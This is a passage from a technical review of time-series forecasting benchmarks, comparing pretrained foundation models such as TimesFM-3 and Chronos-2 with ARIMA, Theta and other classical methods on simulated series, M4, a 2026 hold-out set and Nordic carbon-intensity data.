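where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh noise. If this March was unusually far above last March, 60% of the surprise carries over to April and half of it returns next March. The third term stops the formula from counting the same carry-over twice. The seasonal pattern therefore changes shape slowly over the years.

The last three processes fit neither ARIMA nor exponential smoothing. In the level-break process, values fluctuate around a slowly wandering level. The level jumps 70% of the way through the context, by ten times the standard deviation of the noise. A shop's sales might look like this after a move to larger premises. The jump comes before the forecast starts, so this process tests whether a method forecasts from the new level. Saturating growth follows an S-shaped curve from 20 up to a plateau of 200, and the forecast period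 is in the part where growth is slowing. Intermittent demand resembles monthly orders for a spare part, with none in 70% of the months and about five in each of the others.

### Typical and worst results

TimesFM-3 had the lowest average MASE in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest in 10, and the other classical methods shared the remaining 10. In direct comparisons with ARIMA, TimesFM-3 was significantly better in 11 combinations and significantly worse in 9.

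The methods differ more in how badly they can fail. After adding other foundation models and classical methods to the comparison, Ebrahim and colleagues divided each method's average MASE in each combination by the best method's. The table gives the geometric mean and the worst of each method's ratios.

| Method | Typical ratio to the best | Worst ratio to the best |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
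| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.12 | 2.18 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.13 | 2.22 |
| TiRex | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.14 | 2.75 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 1.30 | 3.06 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.31 | 3.50 |
| Theta | 1.48 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.35 | 5.70 |

TimesFM-3 is never far behind, and its worst ratio is much better than that of any other model in the table. The other four foundation models are typically about as accurate as ARIMA or less accurate, and their worst results are about as bad as ARIMA's or worse. A company may not be able to use TimesFM-3, because Google's licence for the weights excludes commercial use. TimesFM-2.5 has no such restriction, but its worst ratio is 2.18.

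Ebrahim and colleagues chose the worst ratio as a summary after fixing the protocol, so it describes the results rather than testing a prediction. It also depends on the processes they picked. When they drew each series' parameters at random, with or without outliers and heavier-tailed noise, TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to between 1.49 and 1.56. Every classical method's worst ratio was still above 2.

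### Two seasonal cycles and four

ARIMA's worst result came on data from its own family. The table shows the average MASE on the seasonal ARIMA series.

| Method | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 200 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.28 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| Theta | 4.15 | 1.94 | 2.91 | 4.16 |

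With 24 months of data there are only 12 year-on-year changes, and no two are 12 months apart. The ARIMA software needs such pairs to estimate how strongly a change recurs a year later. It selected a non-seasonal model for all 200 short series, although it was told that the data were monthly. With 48 months there are 36 changes and 24 such pairs. The software then selected a seasonal model every time, and from that length on its error was 21% to 24% lower than that of TimesFM-3.

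Exponential smoothing failed in the same way on series generated by its own model. With 24 months of data it never chose a seasonal model, and its MASE was 3.03, against 1.14 for seasonal naive and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. A classical method needs enough data to estimate the right model, even when the series comes from its own model family. Theta, by contrast, estimates one fixed seasonal pattern from the whole history, so a drifting pattern can hurt its forecasts more as the series gets longer.

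TimesFM-3 avoided these failures, but it was also less accurate than seasonal naive on the seasonal ARIMA series at every length. Missing information about the length of the season does not seem to be the reason. When Ebrahim and colleagues gave it the time of year as an extra input on the two seasonal processes, its error rose in seven of eight cases.

ARIMA's poor worst ratio partly reflects how well seasonal naive did with two cycles of data. In one version of the experiment, the classical methods used a test to detect seasonality instead of being given the season. The test needs three cycles, so they all treated the shortest series as non-seasonal, and seasonal naive's MASE rose from 1.09 to 4.26. ARIMA's stayed at 2.30, but the best method was now TimesFM-3, at 1.45, so ARIMA's worst ratio fell to 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55.

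### Level breaks and intermittent demand

After a level break, TimesFM-3's point forecasts were slightly better than the best classical ones on series of 48 and 96 values, and slightly worse on the shortest and longest series. Its 80% intervals were much better. They contained 83% to 89% of the outcomes and were about half as wide as the classical intervals, which contained 97% or more because a jump inside the context makes a classical method overestimate the noise.

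On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3's MASE was 22% to 26% lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method, but a forecast of zero every month had an even lower MASE. MASE favours a forecast of zero when most values are zero, as with daily rainfall. A shop that relied on such a forecast would never restock, although customers order 1.5 parts a month on average.

Quantile loss gives a fairer comparison. TimesFM-3 scored between 0.288 and 0.325, depending on the length of the series, while using the percentiles of the past values, which requires no model, scored between 0.282 and 0.314. Each month in this process is independent of the others, so there is nothing to learn beyond how often each value occurs, and both methods come close to the best possible forecast.

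### A decline on a flat plateau

Ebrahim and colleagues then regenerated the nine processes with a horizon of 48 steps, or four years of monthly data. TimesFM-3 still had a lower worst ratio than ARIMA over the first two years. Over steps 25 to 48 it had the higher one, at 1.80 compared with 1.41 for ARIMA, even with the saturating-growth series excluded. In the typical case, TimesFM-3 remained slightly closer to the best method.

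The three foundation models in this test did worst on the saturating-growth series with 200 values of context. When the forecast began, the curve had completed about 98% of its rise and was almost flat, just below 200. All three models forecast a fall. By step 48, the average forecast was 146 for Chronos-2, 128 for TimesFM-3 and 98 for TimesFM-2.5. Their MASE over the whole horizon was 5.30, 8.37 and 12.22, compared with 2.51 for ARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the last value.

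Ebrahim and colleagues say they cannot establish the cause. The direction of the error fits the pull towards the historical mean that Ghoroghchian and colleagues measured in Chronos-2, since the context averaged only about 66. The length of the forecast also matters. In the 12-step experiment, TimesFM-3's error on the longest series, where the curve had also flattened before the forecast began, was within 2% of the best method's. Many real quantities, such as the number of households with broadband, level off, so a user planning several years ahead should compare the forecast with the recent level before trusting it.

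### From the simulation to the M4 competition

Whether these results apply to real data depends partly on how closely the simulated series resemble real ones. Ebrahim and colleagues compared them with 1,000 monthly series from M4, the 2018 forecasting competition. They measured each series's overall predictability, the strength of its trend and seasonality, and the correlation between its successive changes. They counted an M4 series as covered if at least one simulated series was about as close to it on these measures as other M4 series usually are.

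The nine processes covered 48.5% of the M4 series. Each process formed a tight cluster, and many real series fell in the gaps between clusters. Drawing the parameters at random filled some of the gaps and raised coverage to 75.8%. The M4 series had stronger trends than the simulated ones, and almost none resembled intermittent demand.

Simulated series did little to predict whether TimesFM-3 or ARIMA would do better on the real series they most resembled. For each M4 series, Ebrahim and colleagues took the ten most similar simulated series and used the ratio of TimesFM-3's error to ARIMA's on those ten to predict the same ratio on the real series. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual ratios was 0.06 (95% interval from just below 0 to 0.125), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

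One likely reason for the low correlation is that four measures leave out a lot. A straight line and an S-shaped curve can have equally strong trends but call for very different forecasts. Another is that the ratio on a single series depends heavily on chance. Even in the simulation, a series' length and parameters explained less than a quarter of the variation in this ratio for each process. No method could have predicted individual ratios well, so broader patterns may still carry over despite the low correlation.

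A test with shortened histories shows that some of the simulation results carry over to real data. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast the official 18-month test period of the same M4 series from the last 24, 48 or 96 months of history, and then from the full history, typically 281 months. The table gives the average MASE.

| Method | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
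| TiRex | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Average of three classical methods | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.18 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

The simulated seasonal series were a poor guide to choosing a method for M4. As in the simulation, ARIMA did badly with two seasonal cycles and the foundation models did better. But ARIMA led by 21% to 24% in the simulation with four or more cycles, while on real series TimesFM-3 was still 6% ahead at 48 months. Seasonal naive was the best method on the simulated seasonal ARIMA series with two cycles, but the worst on M4 at every length.

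The M4 data also allow a comparison with the forecasts people submitted in 2018. The competition ranked entries by a combination of two error measures, each divided by the same measure for a simple seasonally adjusted forecast. Lower scores are better. On the 1,000 series, the four best entries scored between 0.831 and 0.849. TiRex scored 0.855, Chronos-2 0.860 and TimesFM-3 0.862, about level with the entries that finished fifth to seventh. The average of the classical methods scored 0.868 and ARIMA alone 0.891.

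These gaps are small, and a statistical test found no significant difference among TimesFM-3, Chronos-2, TiRex, the classical average and six of the entries. The sample also favours long series, which give classical methods the most data to work with. Leakage is possible because the M4 results have been public for years, although Google's documented corpus for TimesFM-3 excludes the monthly M4 data. Leakage would have helped the foundation models, so it cannot explain why four methods from 2018 are still ahead of them. The only real data in the study known to postdate the documented training corpora are a set of US macroeconomic series, on which TimesFM-3 matched the classical methods.

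### Models trained only on simulated series

Ebrahim and colleagues tested models on simulated series and found the results a poor guide to performance on M4, although simulated series have worked very well as training data.

Ansari and colleagues trained a variant of Chronos-2 on generated series alone. It was only slightly less accurate than the full model on GIFT-Eval and on the zero-shot benchmark from the first Chronos paper, though the gap was larger on fev-bench. *TempoPFN* (Moroshan, Siems and colleagues, 2025) took the same approach with a different kind of network and ten generators, which produce step functions, spikes, sawtooth waves and series based on audio synthesis. On three benchmarks, its model beat most models trained on real data. Leakage cannot have helped either model, because neither was trained on real series.

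Simulation can succeed even when it starts from a single classical family of models. In *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on about a billion series built from random seasonal ARIMA processes. Because random coefficients usually give a series that explodes, the researchers first chose how quickly each component of the process dies away, then calculated the coefficients from those choices. They then combined a fast cycle with a slow one, as when the daily pattern of traffic is stronger on weekdays, and added bursts and spikes. The combination of cycles mattered most. Without it, one network's error on GIFT-Eval rose from 0.838 times that of seasonal naive to 0.926.

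The table compares some of their results. The GIFT-Eval figures are again relative to seasonal naive. The last column is the average MASE on more than 100,000 series from M4 and three other forecasting competitions.

| Model | Training data | GIFT-Eval | Competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | Simulated | 0.837 | 0.877 |
| N-BEATS | Simulated | 0.849 | 0.869 |
| Chronos, small | Simulated | 0.878 | 0.896 |
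| Chronos, small | Original corpus | 0.892 | 0.882 |
| Automatic ARIMA | Each test series | 1.074 | 0.843 |

The same small Chronos network did about as well when trained on simulated data as on its original corpus. All three networks trained on simulated data also clearly beat ARIMA on GIFT-Eval, although ARIMA-type equations had generated most of their training data. ARIMA was still the most accurate on the shorter, more regular competition series. Oreshkin and colleagues report that changing the simulator's settings hardly affected the scores, which makes it less likely that they had tuned the simulator to the benchmarks. By late 2026, however, a GIFT-Eval ratio of 0.837 was well behind the leaders, which scored below 0.67.

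### How a network can beat the method that generated its data

Moroshan and colleagues describe training on simulated series as a way to approximate Bayesian inference. Let $x$ be the context, $y$ the future values and $k$ one of the processes in the corpus. The ideal forecast after such training is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k p(y\mid x,k)\,p(k\mid x),\qquad p(k\mid x)\propto p(x\mid k)\,p(k).$$

This is an average of the forecasts that would be right for each process, with process $k$ weighted by $p(k\mid x)$. The weight depends on the share of the corpus that comes from the process, $p(k)$, and on how likely the process is to produce the observed context, $p(x\mid k)$. A sawtooth generator would almost never produce a shop's sales figures, so it gets almost no weight in forecasting them. A corpus can therefore contain many unrealistic series without spoiling the forecasts, as long as it also contains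 something close to the series being forecast.

Automatic ARIMA instead picks one model for each series and forecasts as if that choice were correct. With a short context, several models fit about equally well, so the choice is often wrong. When Ebrahim and colleagues specified which terms to include and used ARIMA to estimate only the coefficients, it beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 combinations with data from ARIMA processes. On three of those processes, choosing the terms from 24 values raised its error by 10% to 14%. A network that averages over many possible models avoids some of this extra error.

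Real networks only approximate the formula, and the contents of the training corpus still matter. Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Pick*, trained small versions of Chronos and Moirai from scratch on the output of 11 generators, one at a time. For Chronos, the CRPS on GIFT-Eval was twice as high with the worst generator as with the best. The exponential smoothing generator was second best for Moirai but worst for Chronos. Its series were equally realistic in both cases, so realism alone cannot determine how useful they are for training.

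An equal mixture of all 11 generators was about as good as the best single generator for Moirai and slightly better for Chronos. For Moirai, the mixture also beat a real corpus of the same size. Its CRPS was 0.733 times that of seasonal naive, compared with 0.830 times for the real corpus. That corpus was a weak baseline, because more than half of it was hourly energy data. For Chronos, the real corpus was better than the mixture.

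The context cannot make a model favour a pattern that its training data lacks. In *SynForecast* (2026), Sprangers, Challu and colleagues trained a small neural network and a set of decision trees on the output of a new library of generators and tested them on M4. On hourly series, the network's error was between 2.4 and 5.4 times that of seasonal naive. The training series were nominally hourly but had almost no daily cycle. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cycle's typical strength was 0.03, compared with 0.92 in M4. Adding daily and weekly cycles cut the error of both models by roughly half, but seasonal naive was still better.

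Elsewhere on M4, training on generated series helped mainly when there was little real data. With a few dozen values per series, it reduced errors by 26% to 34% at three of the five frequencies, compared with training the same network on the target data alone. With full histories, it increased errors at every frequency. A classical baseline was best in nine of ten comparisons. Sprangers and colleagues work for Nixtla, the company that develops the library, so they had little reason to exaggerate these limits. But their network has fewer than 200,000 parameters, against 120 million for Chronos-2, and they suggest that models trained on simulated data may need to be much larger to compete with classical methods.

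### Why good training data can be a poor test

A score on generated test series has no such filter. It is an average,

$$\bar e=\sum_k q_k\,e_k,$$

where $e_k$ is the method's error on process $k$ and $q_k$ is the share of the test series that comes from that process. The researcher chooses the shares, and an irrelevant process counts as much as a relevant one. Ebrahim and colleagues gave each of the nine processes the same share, which is a reasonable way to explore a model's behaviour but does not match any real collection of series.

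Suppose a company has 48-month series of only two kinds, seasonal ARIMA and saturating growth. In the simulation, ARIMA's MASE was 1.014 on the seasonal series and 1.076 on the growth series, while TimesFM-3's was 1.295 and 0.751. With these errors, ARIMA is more accurate on average if more than about 54% of the company's series are seasonal, and TimesFM-3 is more accurate if fewer are. The simulation cannot provide that percentage, and the errors would also differ on real data, as the M4 results show.

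Generated series are better suited to testing how a method reacts to one particular change. Sprangers and colleagues generated pairs of monthly series that were identical except for a sudden shift in level at a chosen date. Seasonal naive forecasts became less accurate only if the shift came within the last year before the forecast. Their network, which received only the last 18 months of data, was almost unaffected by earlier shifts but did badly after recent ones. Exponential smoothing was slightly less accurate after any shift at least six months old. These results don't depend on how common level shifts are in real data.

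Scores can also depend on whether a model was trained on series from the same processes used to test it. Ansari and colleagues list autoregressive processes and exponential smoothing among the generators of training series for Chronos-2, and both are among the nine test processes. Ebrahim and colleagues looked for signs of this effect in TimesFM-3. On series of equal length and predictability, TimesFM-3's advantage over ARIMA was 4% to 6% larger on the break, growth and intermittent processes than on the first five. Training on similar series could explain that difference, but so could the fact that ARIMA's equations do not fit those three processes.

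## Seven groups of series recorded in 2026

A temporal hold-out tests models on real series without the risk of direct leakage. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues called for such tests, and Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran one in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, published in September 2026. They gave 13 methods real series up to the end of 2025 and compared their forecasts with the values recorded from 1 January 2026.

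Three of the seven groups contain daily, weekly and monthly Wikipedia page views, with 500 series in each. The others are hourly weather (300 series), hourly air quality (379), hourly electricity load and generation in Denmark (46) and the European Central Bank's daily exchange rates (29). The forecasts cover 14 steps for daily data, 13 for weekly and 48 for hourly, as in the M4 competition. Monthly forecasts cover eight steps because only eight months of 2026 had passed.

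The researchers chose the lists of cities, currencies and grid data before seeing any results, so they could not favour series that suited one method. The weather and air-quality figures come from reanalysis, which combines measurements with a physical model of the atmosphere and gives smoother series than instruments do. For hourly series, every method received at most 2,016 values (12 weeks) of context. This limit may have reduced Chronos-2's accuracy, since it accepts up to 8,192 values.

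Six of the methods are pretrained: two sizes of Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5, TimesFM-3 and Moirai-2.0. Four are seasonal naive, Theta, and automatic versions of ARIMA and exponential smoothing. The remaining three learn from all the past series in a group. They are LightGBM, which builds decision trees, and two neural networks, an LSTM and N-BEATS.

### Results by group

The table gives the average MASE of the best method of each kind, with seasonal naive counted as classical. The last two columns show how much lower the best pretrained model's error was, so a negative figure means it did worse.

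| Group | Best classical | Best trained network | Best pretrained | Lead over classical | Lead over network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, daily | 0.928 (ARIMA) | 0.870 (N-BEATS) | 0.689 (TimesFM-3) | 26% | 21% |
| Wikipedia, weekly | 1.499 (Theta) | 1.202 (LSTM) | 1.073 (TimesFM-3) | 28% | 11% |
| Wikipedia, monthly | 0.746 (Theta) | 0.786 (LSTM) | 0.620 (Chronos-2) | 17% | 21% |
| Weather | 1.191 (ARIMA) | 1.093 (N-BEATS) | 1.043 (Chronos-2) | 12% | 5% |
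| Air quality | 1.024 (ARIMA) | 0.903 (N-BEATS) | 0.895 (Chronos-2) | 13% | 1% |
| Electricity | 1.045 (Theta) | 1.227 (N-BEATS) | 1.155 (Chronos-2) | −11% | 6% |
| Exchange rates | 2.405 (seasonal naive) | 2.539 (N-BEATS) | 2.390 (Chronos-2) | 1% | 6% |

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi base their conclusions on ranks instead of these averages. They rank the 13 methods on each series, average each method's ranks over the group, and test whether the differences could be due to chance.

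One Danish series records hydroelectric generation in an area with essentially none, and every value is zero except one reading of a millionth of a unit. This made the denominator of MASE almost zero, so two neural networks that forecast slightly positive values received scores of about 400 million and 60 million. These scores raised the networks' group averages into the millions but did not change the conclusion from the ranks. The researchers then excluded any series with fewer than three distinct values, which removed only this one.

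By rank, pretrained models win five groups and Theta leads on electricity. On exchange rates the test finds no difference among the 13 methods.

Theta has the best average rank, 5.04 against 5.70 for TimesFM-3, but its lead is not secure. With 13 methods and 46 series, the standard form of the test requires a gap of about 2.7, and only the LSTM and seasonal naive are that far behind Theta. TimesFM-3 is slightly ahead on weighted quantile loss, at 0.294 against 0.298. The forecasts also cover only two days, New Year's Day and the day after.

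Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi sensibly conclude that the electricity result gives no evidence that pretrained models do better, but doesn't prove that they do worse. Their explanation is less convincing, because they describe the grid data as the most regular in the study, yet by their own measures the weather series are more seasonal and less noisy.

### Exchange rates

The researchers included the exchange-rate group to check whether the benchmark could return a null result. Economists have long found it hard to beat a naive forecast of exchange rates, so a clear winner would have been suspect. The published average ranks give a p-value of about 0.14, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. TimesFM-2.5 has the best average rank, but the researchers rightly refused to count that as a win, which would have given pretrained models six groups out of seven.

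The result is weaker evidence than 29 independent series would provide, because all the rates are quoted against the euro and a movement in the euro shifts them all. The errors were also unusually large.

Suppose each rate follows a random walk with steady volatility, so that its typical change grows with the square root of the number of steps. The seasonal naive forecast here repeats the last seven values. Each of its first seven forecasts therefore uses a value seven steps old, and each of the next seven uses a value 14 steps old. The denominator of MASE is the average change over seven steps, so the expected score is about

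$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2}}{2}\approx 1.2.$$

The actual score was 2.4. Either exchange rates in general moved further than usual in early January, or a few currencies moved very far. A different starting date could have given a different ranking, though it probably wouldn't have made the rates predictable. The pretrained models didn't beat seasonal naive here, but that is weak evidence about how well they generalise, because there may have been no pattern to find.

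### Networks trained on the same kind of series

The headline leads compare pretrained models with methods that learn from one series at a time. On weekly Wikipedia views, TimesFM-3's lead falls from 28% over Theta to 11% over an LSTM trained on the whole group. The LSTM achieves about 70% of the reduction in MASE from Theta to TimesFM-3. Much of the benefit on that group therefore comes from learning across many similar series, which a small network can do without a huge corpus.

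On air quality the lead falls from 13% to 1%, which is too small to trust because retraining from different random starting points changed the trained models' average MASE by up to 8% on some groups. N-BEATS's average rank on air quality is 6.16, which is not significantly different from the leading 5.68. The five wins are over classical methods, and a user who already has a trained network would gain little accuracy on air quality by switching to a pretrained model.

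Pretrained models still lead the best trained network by 21% on daily and monthly Wikipedia views. They also did better than either network on electricity and exchange rates, although neither kind of model clearly beat the best classical method there. Chronos-2 was faster than the alternatives, taking a median of 0.018 seconds per series, compared with 0.063 for N-BEATS, 0.043 for Theta and 3.8 for automatic ARIMA.

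The weekly Wikipedia lead, the largest in the study, has a further weakness. The researchers set the season length to 1 for weekly data, partly because M4 did so and partly because an ARIMA search with a 52-week season ran out of memory. The classical methods therefore could not model a yearly cycle, such as the rise in views of an article about a festival, whereas a pretrained model might detect one in its context.

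### Intervals that are too narrow, with exceptions

All six pretrained models also produce 80% intervals. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi report that these are too narrow in every domain, while the classical models' intervals are consistently too wide. Their coverage figures support this for averages over the seven groups. For example, Moirai-2.0's intervals contain 71% of outcomes on average, and Theta's contain 89%.

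The division between pretrained and classical models is less clear within individual groups. TimesFM-2.5's intervals contain 82% of outcomes on daily Wikipedia views, slightly more than they should. This is the only one of the 42 combinations of pretrained model and group in which the intervals contain too many outcomes. Among the classical models, ARIMA's intervals contain only 74% of outcomes on electricity and 72% on weather, where every pretrained model has higher coverage.

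The shortfall still matters to someone who uses the forecast to decide how much reserve power or stock to hold. On electricity, the pretrained models' intervals contain between 62% and 69% of outcomes, so values fall outside them more than 30% of the time instead of 20%. The date may explain part of this, since the electricity test covers one public holiday and the day after.

On daily Wikipedia views, ARIMA's intervals contain 96% of outcomes and TimesFM-3's contain 79%, but ARIMA's weighted quantile loss is higher, at 0.547 compared with 0.207. Exponential smoothing did far worse on daily and weekly views, with losses of around 100 trillion, because its fitted models became unstable. Its point forecasts on those groups were poor but finite, so the problem does not show up in MASE.

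### Seasonality and noise as explanations

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi expected some property of the series to explain why the leads differ so much. They measured two on the context alone. Seasonal strength comes from splitting a series into a trend, a repeating pattern $S$ and a remainder $R$. Its usual definition is

$$F=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{\operatorname{Var}(S+R)}\right),$$

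which is 0 when there is no repeating pattern and 1 when the pattern leaves no remainder. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the step-to-step changes are spread over slow and fast cycles. It is close to 1 for pure noise and lower when a few cycles dominate. The table gives the median for each group, in order of entropy.

| Group | Seasonal strength | Spectral entropy | Lead over classical |
|---|---|---|---|
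| Wikipedia, daily | 0.10 | 0.93 | 26% |
| Exchange rates | 0.00 | 0.93 | 1%, not significant |
| Wikipedia, weekly | 0.00 | 0.92 | 28% |
| Wikipedia, monthly | 0.06 | 0.87 | 17% |
| Air quality | 0.34 | 0.84 | 13% |
| Electricity | 0.47 | 0.83 | −11% |
| Weather | 0.77 | 0.69 | 12% |

Strong seasonality does not produce a large lead. The weather series are the most seasonal, but the lead there is less than half that on weekly Wikipedia views, possibly because ARIMA can estimate a clean daily cycle from the series itself, which leaves less for pretraining to add. However, the seasonal strength for weekly Wikipedia views would be zero whatever the data looked like, because with a season length of 1 there is no repeating pattern to extract.

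The researchers reject entropy as well, because exchange rates are as noisy as Wikipedia views and show no lead. That may be premature. Without exchange rates, the other six groups fall in nearly the same order by entropy as by lead, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Exchange rates could be an exception, since no method can gain much on a series that is close to unpredictable. Pretraining may help most when a series has some predictable behaviour but is too noisy for a method to learn it from that series alone. Still, three of the six groups are Wikipedia views, so this pattern rests on only four domains.

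### The case for domain familiarity

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi favour another explanation, domain familiarity. Wikipedia page views make up about 98% of the time points in the corpus that Das and colleagues built for the first TimesFM. The page views in the test date from 2026, so TimesFM cannot have memorised them, but it had trained on the same kind of series at the same three frequencies.

A large lead on Wikipedia could just mean that page views suit all pretrained models, so the researchers ranked the six pretrained models against one another on every series. All six forecast the same values, so a series that is hard for all of them does not favour any. The TimesFM models ranked an average of 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on Wikipedia, compared with 0.09 places better on the other four domains.

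The difference is statistically clear but modest. A rank-biserial correlation of −0.13 means that TimesFM's advantage is larger on a randomly chosen Wikipedia series than on a randomly chosen other series about 56% of the time, counting ties as half. The test treats all 2,254 series as independent, which they are not, because neighbouring cities share their weather and every forecast starts on the same date.

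#### What the other corpora contain

Other model families besides TimesFM have trained on page views. The first Chronos corpus had about 274 million daily page-view values, and Chronos-2 trained on page views too. *Moirai 2.0* (2025) lists the GIFT-Eval pretraining collection among its training data. That collection includes weekly and extended daily versions of a dataset called Web Traffic, according to *FlowState* (2025), the paper on IBM's forecasting model. The original Web Traffic series are daily views of about 145,000 Wikipedia articles, according to the competition description reproduced in *DSGym* (2026).

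The comparison is therefore between more exposure and less, rather than none. The difference in volume is still very large, since the first TimesFM corpus had 115 billion daily page-view values. But this overstates the difference in training, because Das and colleagues gave equal weight to hourly, daily, weekly and monthly data.

The two TimesFM models and Chronos-2 scored almost the same on monthly page views, where the familiarity argument implies that TimesFM should have its clearest advantage. The TimesFM models scored 0.621 and 0.623, and Chronos-2 scored 0.620. The TimesFM corpus had 63 million monthly page-view series, while Chronos-2's listed page views are only hourly, daily and weekly.

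Weather fits the argument better. The Chronos corpora include WeatherBench, with about 79 billion hourly values derived from ERA5, the same reanalysis that supplied the test series. Chronos-2 ranked first on weather, and the Chronos models did slightly better on average than the TimesFM models. Weather is arguably a second matching domain, though Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their evidence as resting on only one.

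Familiarity explains much less about where pretrained models beat classical methods. Every family in the test had been pretrained on large amounts of weather or electricity data. The GIFT-Eval pretraining collection alone has 15.7 billion hourly values of energy use in buildings, and Google Research lists most of that collection in TimesFM-3's corpus. Yet the pretrained models led by 12% on weather and had no lead on electricity. National generation differs from a building's consumption, so familiarity may depend on a closer resemblance than a shared broad label such as "electricity" indicates.

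#### A rival explanation

Comparing models on identical series removes differences in overall difficulty, but one model may still handle a particular kind of series better. For example, TimesFM could be better at noisy data for reasons unrelated to Wikipedia. The published average ranks among all 13 methods allow a rough check. The TimesFM models ranked above the Chronos models by 1.3 places on daily Wikipedia views, 0.9 on weekly Wikipedia views, 0.5 on exchange rates, 0.4 on air quality, 0.3 on monthly Wikipedia views and 0.2 on electricity. They ranked 0.2 places below the Chronos models on weather.

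That order closely follows spectral entropy. The advantage on air quality, which is spiky, is at least as large as the one on monthly Wikipedia views. The figure of 0.09 for all other domains combines the air quality advantage with the deficit on weather, so it does not show how much the results vary.

Results from the newest model of each family restore some support for the familiarity argument. TimesFM-3's average error was 6% lower than Chronos-2's on daily Wikipedia views and 3% lower on weekly ones. On the other five groups, including the noisy exchange rates, Chronos-2 was level or slightly ahead. Domain familiarity is a reasonable explanation for the daily and weekly results, but this study cannot separate its effect from that of differences in model design. Training the same network with and without page views would test this much more directly.

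### What a later test period leaves open

The study describes all its pretrained models as published before 1 January 2026, but Jain and Sen announced TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026, when the longest test window was ending. For that model, the evidence that the test data were held out is the documentation of its training corpus. Google Research lists no page views after November 2023 and no search trends after 2022. The remaining data are artificial or augmented series and the GIFT-Eval collection, which dates from 2024. If this list is complete, TimesFM-3 did not train on any of the test values.

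The main result does not depend on TimesFM-3 either. Without it, TimesFM-2.5 would have the lowest error on daily and weekly Wikipedia views, and the leads over classical methods would be 25% and 27% instead of 26% and 28%.

A model may have trained on earlier parts of a series even when the test dates are new. TimesFM has trained on Wikipedia views, so testing it on later views mostly measures how well it continues a familiar kind of series, and perhaps some of the same series. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose holding out whole domains as well as dates, which would require developers to disclose their corpora in more detail than most do. They also point out that openly published data are the easiest to test on but the most likely to resemble a training corpus.

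Testing from a single starting date is a limitation that more data can fix. A rolling test, as Hyndman recommends, would show whether the electricity and air-quality results hold beyond the first two days of January. Each new model would need fresh dates, because developers can train on the 2026 values once they are public.

*TS-Arena*, a live forecasting platform, avoids the dispute over release dates by requiring forecasts before the outcomes exist. Readers therefore don't have to rely on a developer's account of when the training data end, as they do for TimesFM-3. However, a model can still be familiar with the domain, for example if it was trained on billions of page views and then forecasts next week's views.

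## Carbon intensity, satellites and other newly collected data

Theta's lead on Danish electricity came from two days of forecasts from a single starting date. In *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, Nicolaysen (2026) tested forecasts from 375 starting dates on related data from Norway and Sweden. The series record carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity, in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. Forecasting it a few days ahead lets people move flexible consumption, such as car charging, to cleaner hours.

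### Nine Nordic zones, four days ahead

Norway and Sweden have nine electricity bidding zones between them. Nicolaysen calculated each zone's hourly carbon intensity from the output of each type of power station. Every method then forecast the 96 hours after midnight on each starting date.

The foundation models were Chronos-2 and two sizes of Timestral, with 5 million and 209 million parameters. They received only the zone's last 8,192 hourly values, about 11 months. The two main baselines came unchanged from Khepri v1.5, software that Nicolaysen had published earlier. One is a seasonal ARIMA model with a daily cycle, which forecasts from the last 45 days. The other is a LightGBM model that uses the current value, 24 earlier ones, the day of the week, the month and the number of hours ahead. None of the models had weather forecasts.

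The baselines had the advantage of training on the zones they forecast. However, their training data ended in December 2023, so their parameters were one to two years old during the 2025 test. Regular refitting might have lowered their errors.

Nicolaysen fixed the design, the analysis code and the rule for judging the results before producing any foundation-model forecast. Outsiders can check the timestamp on the Bitcoin blockchain. The first test period has 361 starting dates in 2025. Leakage is possible in this period, because Timestral's repository gives no cutoff date for its training data and most of the year came before the release of Chronos-2. The hold-out has 14 starting dates, beginning on 16 October 2026, the day after Mistral released Timestral. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error, averaged over the nine zones.

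| Method | 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | 6.213 | 8.005 |
| Timestral-5M | 6.253 | 8.415 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.395 | 8.494 |
| LightGBM | 7.347 | 9.223 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 7.561 | 9.332 |

All three foundation models had lower errors than both baselines in both periods. In 2025 they led by 0.95 to 1.35 percentage points, far more than chance would explain, and each beat both baselines in all nine zones. The larger Timestral's error was 14% to 24% lower than seasonal ARIMA's, depending on the zone.

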